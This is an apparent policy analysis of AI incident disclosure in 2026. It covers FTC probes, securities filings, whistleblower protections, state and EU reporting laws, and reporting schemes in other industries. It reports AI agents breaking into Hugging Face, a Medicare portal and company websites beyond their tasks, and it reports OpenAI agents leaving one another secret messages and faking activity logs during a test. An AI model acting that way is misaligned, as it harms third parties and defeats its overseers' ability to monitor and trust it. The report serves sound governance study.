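In October 2026 the FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, began demanding evidence from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had been quicker to report its incidents. Whether the demands mean that its candor earned it nothing depends on what the agency was investigating.

The FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. A person familiar with the matter told Curi that the probe focused on possible consumer protection violations. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including misleading users. By requesting marketing materials along with incident records, it can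 compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew.

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the agency launched its probe during the summer. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic had just warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny and that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

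Anthropic did not report its visa applications and homicide tip until October, so those reports can't have started an investigation that began in the summer. But they may have influenced the demands, which the FTC sent five days after Anthropic published its account. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House task force that had rebuked the company that week.

Google's treatment somewhat supports the view that the government punishes candor. Curi reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI received subpoenas in the first round. Google, which had disclosed its model's intrusions into three companies' websites only after a newspaper asked, received none. However, the FTC said it would send more demands later. OpenAI and Anthropic also had more known incidents than Google, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration.

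The safer conclusion is that disclosing incidents did not protect Anthropic from an investigation. This is a modest finding, because the FTC had good reason to look at any company whose models had broken into other people's systems. Candor could still help Anthropic later, when the FTC decides whether to sue and what remedies to seek. A company that has published its failures is harder to accuse of deceiving customers about them, provided its advertising was equally honest. In the SEC cases, too, cooperation had different effects on whether the agency brought a case and on the size of the penalty.

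### AI incidents in securities filings

Investors also rely on companies for bad news, and American law already penalizes listed companies that mislead them. These companies' filings can therefore show how much companies disclose when they have a legal duty, though the duty covers only what would matter to a reasonable investor.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 U.S.-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and event-driven filings over the next 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

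| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Reported only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Warned in general terms about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the type of harm in the incident. For example, a company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice might have warned investors about chatbots or about dangerous products, but not about chatbots giving dangerous advice.

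The incidents that companies reported to investors mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise. Severe incidents did not clearly receive more disclosure than mild ones, but with seven cases in the first two rows of the table, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

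The main result is fairly robust. A second person coded 68 of the incidents and agreed 85% of the time, although the two coders disagreed about all three cases in the second row. Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that seemed to have no specific disclosure, and found nothing their search had missed. A check of 40 incidents can't rule out a miss rate of about 7%, but even at that rate, companies would have disclosed fewer than a tenth of the incidents in any specific way.

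But the study is weak evidence of concealment. Nearly all of its incidents were already in the news, so leaving them out of company filings did not keep them secret. The researchers did not search press releases, earnings calls or company websites, and they did not establish that any incident was important enough for the law to require disclosure. They also excluded private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents.

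*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied a looser test to more incidents. It took 1,901 incidents for which the company involved had made filings both before and after, and checked whether the company had ever mentioned that type of risk, using a list of 24 types. For half of the incidents, the company had mentioned it neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of failures such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news and elections. Language models did most of the classification, but they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

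Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that filings record the risks companies face but omit much of the harm to other people. They suggest that authorities could change this by holding companies to account, since investors care about harms that lead to fines. But fines would also give companies more reason to hide incidents that nobody has noticed, unless hiding them would cost even more.

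### Employees as a check on silence

Many employees may know what a company's report left out, and any of them can tell a regulator. More than 100 people at Cruise had heard about the dragging before its first briefing. If each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, and they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance that at least one will tell falls to 18%. How a company treats employees who talk to outsiders can therefore greatly affect whether it can keep a secret.

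In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their outside review.

The three gave different accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He maintained that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT staff to remove it.

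OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

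Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. A company has to control who reads executives' email and who sees its unfixed security flaws, and the contact person for an outside review is not entitled to share everything. But OpenAI gave no specifics in public, and Korbak and Balesni say it gave them none in private. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", which assumes that the researchers' account is right.

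Whichever account is true, the dismissals may discourage other employees from being open with reviewers. The three warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and Balesni and Korbak later criticized the company in Roose and Newton's (2026) interview, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*. An employee who saw OpenAI's contact person for METR lose his job, and who doesn't know why, has reason to say less to the next reviewer. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff exactly what they may share, even if privacy prevents it from discussing the three cases.

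California's SB 53 offers employees some protection, but it seems to fit these cases poorly. According to the text on FindLaw, the law bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. That list does not include outside evaluators or journalists. The employee must also reasonably believe either that the developer has violated the state's frontier AI law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

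Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who knew about the German wiki would have had trouble showing that it met that test, unless keeping it secret also broke the law.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation, but protects those who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Exactly who belongs to that group is unclear, so an engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else may be unable to tell in advance whether the law applies.

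Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, according to LegiScan's summary of the act, *CA SB53*. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the company must update the reporting employee every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone accused in the report. This could help information from engineers reach senior managers who would otherwise not hear it, but it does not require those managers to tell anyone else.

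### How often concealment fails

A company has to weigh these drawbacks against the chance that the incident will become public anyway. In 2026 that chance looked high. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, credits public knowledge of recent incidents to independent researchers, companies that agents had breached, government evaluators and the developers themselves. Hugging Face found the intrusion into its own systems, two researchers found the German wiki by searching the open web, and The Wall Street Journal learned of Google's incident before Google had disclosed it.

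However, only some of these discoveries exposed concealment. OpenAI knew about the wiki, and Google apparently knew about its model's intrusions. But OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face intrusion when Hugging Face announced it, and apparently did not know about RubyGems either. Those two cases show that outsiders can detect what a developer has missed, which should worry a company with poor monitoring, but they are weaker evidence that a company deliberately keeping quiet would be found out.

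No one can count the incidents that companies have hidden successfully, so no one can calculate how often concealment fails. If outsiders exposed five hidden incidents in a year, the failure rate would be 50% out of ten hidden incidents but 5% out of 100. Each company can estimate this rate better than its regulator can, because it knows how many of its own unreported incidents have stayed secret.

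## What AI incident reporting laws require, and what they miss

A legal duty to report removes a company's choice about disclosure, but only for incidents the law covers. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met the threshold in any American state law. The developers' disclosures of 2026 were therefore mostly voluntary, at least in the United States.

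There is no general federal duty to disclose AI incidents either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) examines other laws that might apply. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal information. But a developer that sees alarming behavior in its own tests may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody has lost data or money and no industry-specific rule applies.

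California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers that follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only California's SB 53 was in force during the incidents of 2026, because the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft.

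The European Union's AI Act has two reporting rules. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The table also includes the crash-reporting order from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, in the version that was in force when Cruise violated it.

| Regime | Deadline | What starts it | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
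|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
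| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
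| NHTSA order, 2023 | One day, with an update on the tenth | Learning of the crash | NHTSA | Civil penalties; Cruise paid $1.5 million |

### What the states count as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
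- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an agent that did $900 million in damage without hurting or deceiving anyone would probably not trigger a report.

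These laws require incident reports from any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. But the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, so a smaller developer that fails to report faces no penalty under these laws.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

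On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

The intrusion clearly doesn't meet the parts of the definition that require harm. It injured nobody, and nobody has suggested that it cost anything like $1 billion. Whether it meets the part about deceptive models is less clear. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked some of their own activity logs. They did this during a test, but the law excuses deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack.

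The remaining question is whether the agents' behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that will break into a company to get the answers to a test might do much worse with a more dangerous goal, but what these agents did was far from killing 50 people. The law gives no method for deciding, and the developer decides first, because it has to judge whether to file a report.

Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and its outside reviewers published their findings, so the state may have known little about the deception. An agency that relies on a developer for the facts can't independently determine whether an incident has crossed the threshold.

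Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law will do little to settle that. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymized totals. If the total is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether no critical safety incidents occurred or developers failed to report them.

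State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his would have covered the intrusion. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed the earlier bill at the time and have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

### When the deadline starts

The event that starts the count matters more than whether the deadline is 15 days or 72 hours. In the invented case of the purchasing agent that placed orders with a real medical supplier, suppose the orders delayed a shipment and a patient died. The developer noticed unexpected network traffic on 3 March and matched the orders to its own test on 28 April. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident on 28 April and so had until 13 May to report it.

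The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the 72 hours once a developer has learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. If engineers knew of the death and saw on 20 March that the orders fit the timing of one of their tests, the report would probably be due on 23 March, 51 days earlier than in California. The developer could not gain time by asking its engineers to delay writing down a conclusion.

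New York's deadline is less clear. The New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026) gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning the relevant facts. It doesn't specify that the earlier date counts, so a developer might argue that it can choose. Illinois's later law kept only the second option.

All three states also require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

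### Short reports and optional corrections

A company can satisfy these laws with very little detail. On California's reporting form, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was using the model internally. It does not have to submit logs, explain the cause or name the victims. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, and it would have fit this format.

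Under all three laws, a developer that learns more later "may file an amended report", so none of them expressly requires a company to correct an account that turns out to be wrong.

The states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Since an omission can make a true statement misleading, the ban might apply if a developer hid the worst fact when it reported an incident. But the developer could argue that the incident had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

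The provision on safety frameworks may be easier to use. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and not make misleading claims about whether they do. The framework must cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risk that models will get around oversight. A company that gave a false account of how it handled an escaped agent could violate this provision even if the escape was too minor to require a report.

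The penalties are small for companies of this size. If hidden incidents come to light 30% of the time, a $1 million penalty makes reporting worthwhile only when reporting costs less than $300,000. A $3 million penalty, which the Illinois General Assembly and New York allow for repeat violations, raises that limit to $900,000. The laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation but set no separate scale for late, false or missing reports.

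Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, not its section on incident reports. The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own plan for handling incidents, but would not directly check whether it had reported every incident it should have.

### Who can read a report

Journalists cannot use public records requests to obtain incident reports in any of the three states. Officials may share the reports with other state agencies and, in California and Illinois, with federal agencies. Otherwise, they publish only anonymized totals.

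This confidentiality removes one reason to withhold facts, the fear of immediate press coverage, but it does less to ease the fear of lawsuits. Each of the three laws either creates no private right to sue or doesn't mention one, but none stops plaintiffs from seeking a report through a court or limits how a prosecutor may use it. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report directly and is the only official who can sue for penalties under the act. A company's lawyers will probably review a draft report with that in mind.

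### European deadlines in the Act and in the Code

The European deadlines are easy to mix up because they come from different documents. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most capable models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Article 55 does not give a number of days.

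The reporting deadlines for those models come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Its signatories promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Article 73 sets similar deadlines that are legally binding, but they apply to high-risk systems.

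OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. If it realized on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face intrusion, the Code's five-day limit gave it until 25 July to send a first report. The Act has no five-day rule, but a company that missed the Code's limit would have broken its commitment under the Code, and the AI Office could treat that as a sign of undue delay.

The Code also makes some use of near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and reassess whether their safety measures are adequate, but they need not report each one. The Code also suggests monitoring public forums for signs of how people use a model, which might have led OpenAI to the German wiki, but companies may choose other methods instead.

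### Did EU law require OpenAI to report?

Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

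One can argue that the Hugging Face intrusion did not have to be reported because it did none of these things. No one was hurt, Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and replacing stolen credentials may not amount to serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta consider this reading arguable. The duty to report is also in doubt because the Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market, and one of the two models behind the intrusion was unreleased, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

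The European Commission states in its guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which supports a duty to report them. The Code also sets a separate deadline for reporting breaches, which would make little sense if they did not count. An intrusion can also harm property or rights indirectly, through repair costs or exposed personal data. But the guidelines are not binding, and neither they nor a voluntary code can add a fifth result to the four in the Act's definition. Only a court could settle whether the duty exists, and no court has had to decide.

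The argument against a duty to report is stronger for the German wiki. Hennis finds it hard to fit a mostly dormant site full of agents' messages into any part of the definition. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The Code may have made that easier by stating that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". That statement is not a safe harbor, because it does not limit what officials or plaintiffs may do with the facts in the report. OpenAI had also just conceded that it needed to disclose more, so arguing over a definition that week would have looked bad.

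### The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI

The AI Office gained its powers to investigate and fine these developers on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office can fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, so these powers may not yet apply to every model a company runs.

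That month, JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told EU officials about unauthorized cyber activity by their models. In September the Commission confirmed that it had also received OpenAI's report on the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying "we remain in close contact with OpenAI". The Commission announced no enforcement step, but it began sending AI companies formal requests for information about security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* distinguishes these requests from findings that anyone broke the law.

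According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office then judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. They still described the case that way on 30 November, and they do not specify what the office thought was missing. Regnier's comments on the wiki report hint at what the office looks for. He called incident reports "not just a tick-box" and said that a company must be precise about the measures it intends to take. A report could therefore describe an incident well and still be insufficient because it is vague about those measures. That may be what happened in the Hugging Face case, but this is only a guess, since Regnier was discussing a different report.

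The investigation shows one advantage of the European system. The AI Office can demand documents and fine a company whose answer is incomplete or misleading, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. OpenAI must answer a formal request even if its original report was voluntary. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no similar power to demand more information.

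GovAI notes that the European system does not require independent investigations of incidents, or require developers to routinely tell one another what they learn from them. Outsiders also cannot check whether companies report on time, because neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said when the wiki report arrived, as Hennis points out.

### How NHTSA's order differs

NHTSA's order avoids several of these problems. It applies to crashes, so a company can decide whether to report without estimating a catastrophic risk. It also covers many crashes that caused no serious injuries, including the four whose reports Cruise later had to complete.

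The order is also more specific about content. It requires post-crash details and a second report on the tenth day, so Cruise clearly violated it in both reports by leaving out the dragging. Under SB 53, which requires a "short and plain statement," Cruise could have argued that its account complied.

The order works partly because crashes are hard to hide. Other drivers, the police and hospitals often know about one, so NHTSA has some chance of noticing a missing report. But an AI agent can leave its test environment without anyone outside the developer knowing, so an AI regulator that copied NHTSA's form would still have trouble noticing missing reports.

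### OpenAI's own deadlines

OpenAI has promised to disclose some of what these laws leave out. The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days and revealed six new ones at the same time. Twelve days is shorter than California's deadline but four times as long as New York's.

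The value of such a promise depends on which event starts the period. OpenAI had documented its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August. A twelve-day limit counted from that date would have required disclosure by 24 August, 17 days before the company emailed the Australian government. If counted from the breach, the limit would have expired at the start of July, quite possibly before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

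A voluntary deadline can become enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so if OpenAI included its deadlines in its framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million when it missed one. The Federal Trade Commission might also treat a broken public promise as deceptive. But these risks give a cautious company a reason not to set a deadline.

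### Federal demands and guidance

The White House has relied on agreements and demands. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta report that the signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits. In October, the president's task force demanded that all AI companies report incidents immediately.

At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts, and a public statement cannot create that legal duty. The government can pressure developers in other ways, as its June order restricting access to Anthropic's models showed, so a developer that ignored the task force would be taking more of a political risk than a legal one.

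The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines an incident more precisely. Its definition of a "control incident" does not require harm, so the Medicare breach, the Hugging Face intrusion and much of what happened on the German wiki appear to fit. The definition excludes near misses because the agent must have acted.

The guidance is voluntary, but state laws could make it binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, and any violation of it counts as a violation of state law. New York has a similar provision and also requires copies of the reports. Illinois accepts only federal rules that also require independent audits.

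The October guidance may not qualify, since it would need to set reporting standards comparable to the states'. Few developers would volunteer to use a broader definition of an incident than the law requires. The provision is more likely to matter if Congress passes a reporting law.

### Which parts of candor the rules enforce

The table compares the rules by the four parts of candor. "Goodwill" means that a company faces no specific legal penalty for falling short.

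| Rules | Completeness | Initiative | Speed | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Minimal contents; corrections optional | Required above a high threshold | Fixed deadlines | State officials |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enforced mainly through follow-up requests | Required above a disputed threshold | No fixed deadline | AI Office |
| NHTSA order | Detailed form and required update | Required for many minor crashes too | Fixed deadlines | NHTSA |
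| OpenAI's framework | Goodwill | Goodwill | Goodwill, with a public deadline | Goodwill |
| White House demand and federal guidance | Goodwill | Goodwill | Goodwill | Goodwill |

Legislators have focused mostly on how quickly companies report, probably because a deadline is easy to write and check. But the state deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, so they do not penalize slow detection. Even if Anthropic's false homicide tip had been reportable, a 72-hour rule would have shortened only the nine days between discovery and notice, not the 72 days before discovery. Article 55 is somewhat better because it also requires companies to keep track of serious incidents, which a company with poor monitoring cannot do.

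The laws can make developers come forward only where a regulator has some way to learn that a report is missing. The states accept incident reports from the public, and the Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users. Both could help, but a member of the public is unlikely to see an internal failure, and an employee has to decide that speaking up is worth the risk.

The state laws support completeness the least, although most of the penalties Cruise paid were for an omission. A company that files three accurate sentences on time has probably complied. It can leave out that its engineers ignored an earlier warning, unless the omission makes the rest misleading.

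The rules on channel all direct reports to the government, and none of the AI laws in the first table requires a developer to tell an organization that its model harmed it. Breach notification laws may require someone to tell people whose personal data leaked, but they would not have helped Services Australia, which lost non-public statistics, or the moderator who spent June deleting agents' posts from the German wiki. OpenAI could have reported both incidents to every regulator on time without telling either victim.

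## How reporting duties can reward honest reports

Under the state AI laws, a developer can be safer filing a short report than a full one. Regulators of pilots, polluters, corporate crime and personal data faced this problem earlier, and several wrote rules meant to make honest reporting the safer choice. The exclusions in those rules matter as much as the rewards, because they often leave out the incidents a regulator would most want to hear about.

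### Aviation: a report that works like insurance

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot recalls clipping the corner of the controlled airspace near a busy airport while flying around California. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nothing dramatic happened, but the incident led to a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

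The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, but the reports go to NASA, which can do neither. NASA removes the names and returns a dated slip to the pilot as proof of filing. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report in an enforcement case unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspension on a pilot who:

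- filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it
- acted inadvertently
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence
- had no other violation on record in the previous five years

A pilot therefore loses almost nothing by filing and benefits only if the FAA finds out about the incident independently, so filing is more like buying insurance than confessing.

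The scheme grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later, expecting pilots to be franker with an agency that could not punish them.

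NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about events that nobody else would have recorded. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when doing so is safe and useful to them, but it does not show how many would report without the waiver. The reports also do not measure how common a hazard is, since a rise may only mean that more pilots chose to file.

The FAA's waiver covers only "inadvertent" violations, a limit that would cause trouble in AI. In 1979 a Western Airlines captain, Lowell Ferguson, landed a passenger jet at the wrong airport in Wyoming, filed a report and claimed the waiver. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 1982. It reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of milk acts inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the edge of the table has made a choice, even without wanting the milk to spill. By that reasoning,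 a developer that switches off safeguards for a test, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face intrusion, has also made a choice, even if it didn't want the result. If legislators copied the word "inadvertent" into an AI law, the waiver might exclude much of what went wrong in 2026.

Anonymity would not transfer easily from aviation to AI either. The technology company TinyFish compares the aviation system with SAFE, an AI reporting scheme run by an alliance. SAFE has no independent recipient for reports and no protection from enforcement, and its plan to remove names is still a principle. Even if the alliance removed names, a report that described the model or the victim would often reveal which developer sent it, because there are only a few frontier developers.

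### Discounts for polluters and corporate offenders

The US Environmental Protection Agency's penalties usually have two parts, one that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule and one that reflects how serious the violation was. Under the agency's audit policy, whose main terms date from 2000, a company that meets nine conditions doesn't pay the second part. A company that meets all of them except the first, which is to have found the violation through an audit or a compliance system, gets 75% off that part. If the second part would have been $2 million, a company that found its violation by chance but met the other eight conditions would pay $500,000 of it.

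The company must report the violation in writing within 21 days, before the government or another outsider has found it, and must usually correct it within 60 days. The 21 days begin when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing a violation may have occurred, so managers cannot delay the deadline by leaving a warning unread. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious harm, repeat violations at the same site within three years, or violations found through legally required monitoring. These exclusions help explain why thousands of facilities came forward but mostly reported paperwork violations.

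Under the May 2025 version of its policy, the Justice Department's Criminal Division declines to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as especially serious or repeated misconduct. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A company that reports in good faith but misses one of the conditions can get an agreement not to prosecute and 75% off the low end of the fine range. A company that cooperates without having reported gets at most 50% off. If an employee complains internally and then goes to the government before the company does, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint.

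The policy began in 2016 as a pilot for foreign bribery cases. In 2017, Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, announced that the bribery unit had received 30 voluntary disclosures during the 18-month pilot, compared with 18 in the previous 18 months. The increase is encouraging but weak evidence. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, and companies may have come forward for other reasons.

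Prosecutors give full credit only to a company that had no existing duty to disclose, and the environmental policy has a similar condition. An AI law that required reporting could therefore deprive developers of the credit they would have earned by reporting voluntarily. To avoid that, legislators would have to write lower penalties into the law for developers who report promptly and completely.

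### Data breaches: notify first, complete later

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes reporting compulsory and offers almost no leniency. An organization that loses control of personal data must tell its national regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If it takes longer, it must explain why. The notice covers what happened, roughly how many people and records were affected, the likely consequences, the organization's response and a named contact. If the organization lacks some of this information, it may send the rest in phases.

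The GDPR also requires an organization to keep a record of every breach, including those it did not have to report, so that the regulator can check the organization's decisions later. When setting a fine, regulators consider whether the organization notified them of the breach, but the GDPR does not guarantee a lower fine for reporting.

Britain's data regulator received about 14,000 breach reports in the first year of these rules, up from about 3,300 the year before. Most organizations in Britain had no general duty to report before then, so the new duty clearly led to more reports. The figures don't show whether letting organizations report in phases made the reports better. The regulator closed about 82% of the cases it finished that year without requiring the organization to do anything.

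| Scheme | Deadline | Recipient | What the reporter gains | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports | 10 days | NASA | No fine or suspension | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, recent violators |
| Environmental audit policy | 21 days from discovery | Environmental Protection Agency | 75% or 100% off the penalty for seriousness | Serious harm, repeat violations, legally required monitoring |
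| Corporate crime policy | Reasonably prompt | Criminal Division | No prosecution, or a smaller fine | Aggravating circumstances, existing duty to disclose |
| GDPR | 72 hours from awareness | National data regulator | Time to complete the report | Breaches unlikely to put anyone at risk need no report |

Compulsory reports can also provide better data than voluntary or journalistic ones. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 driverless-car incidents from a public database built on news coverage, where the average reporting delay was 170 days. Their reliable benchmark was the collision reports and mileage data that California requires from test operators, because only those allowed them to calculate incidents per mile.

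### GovAI's recommendations

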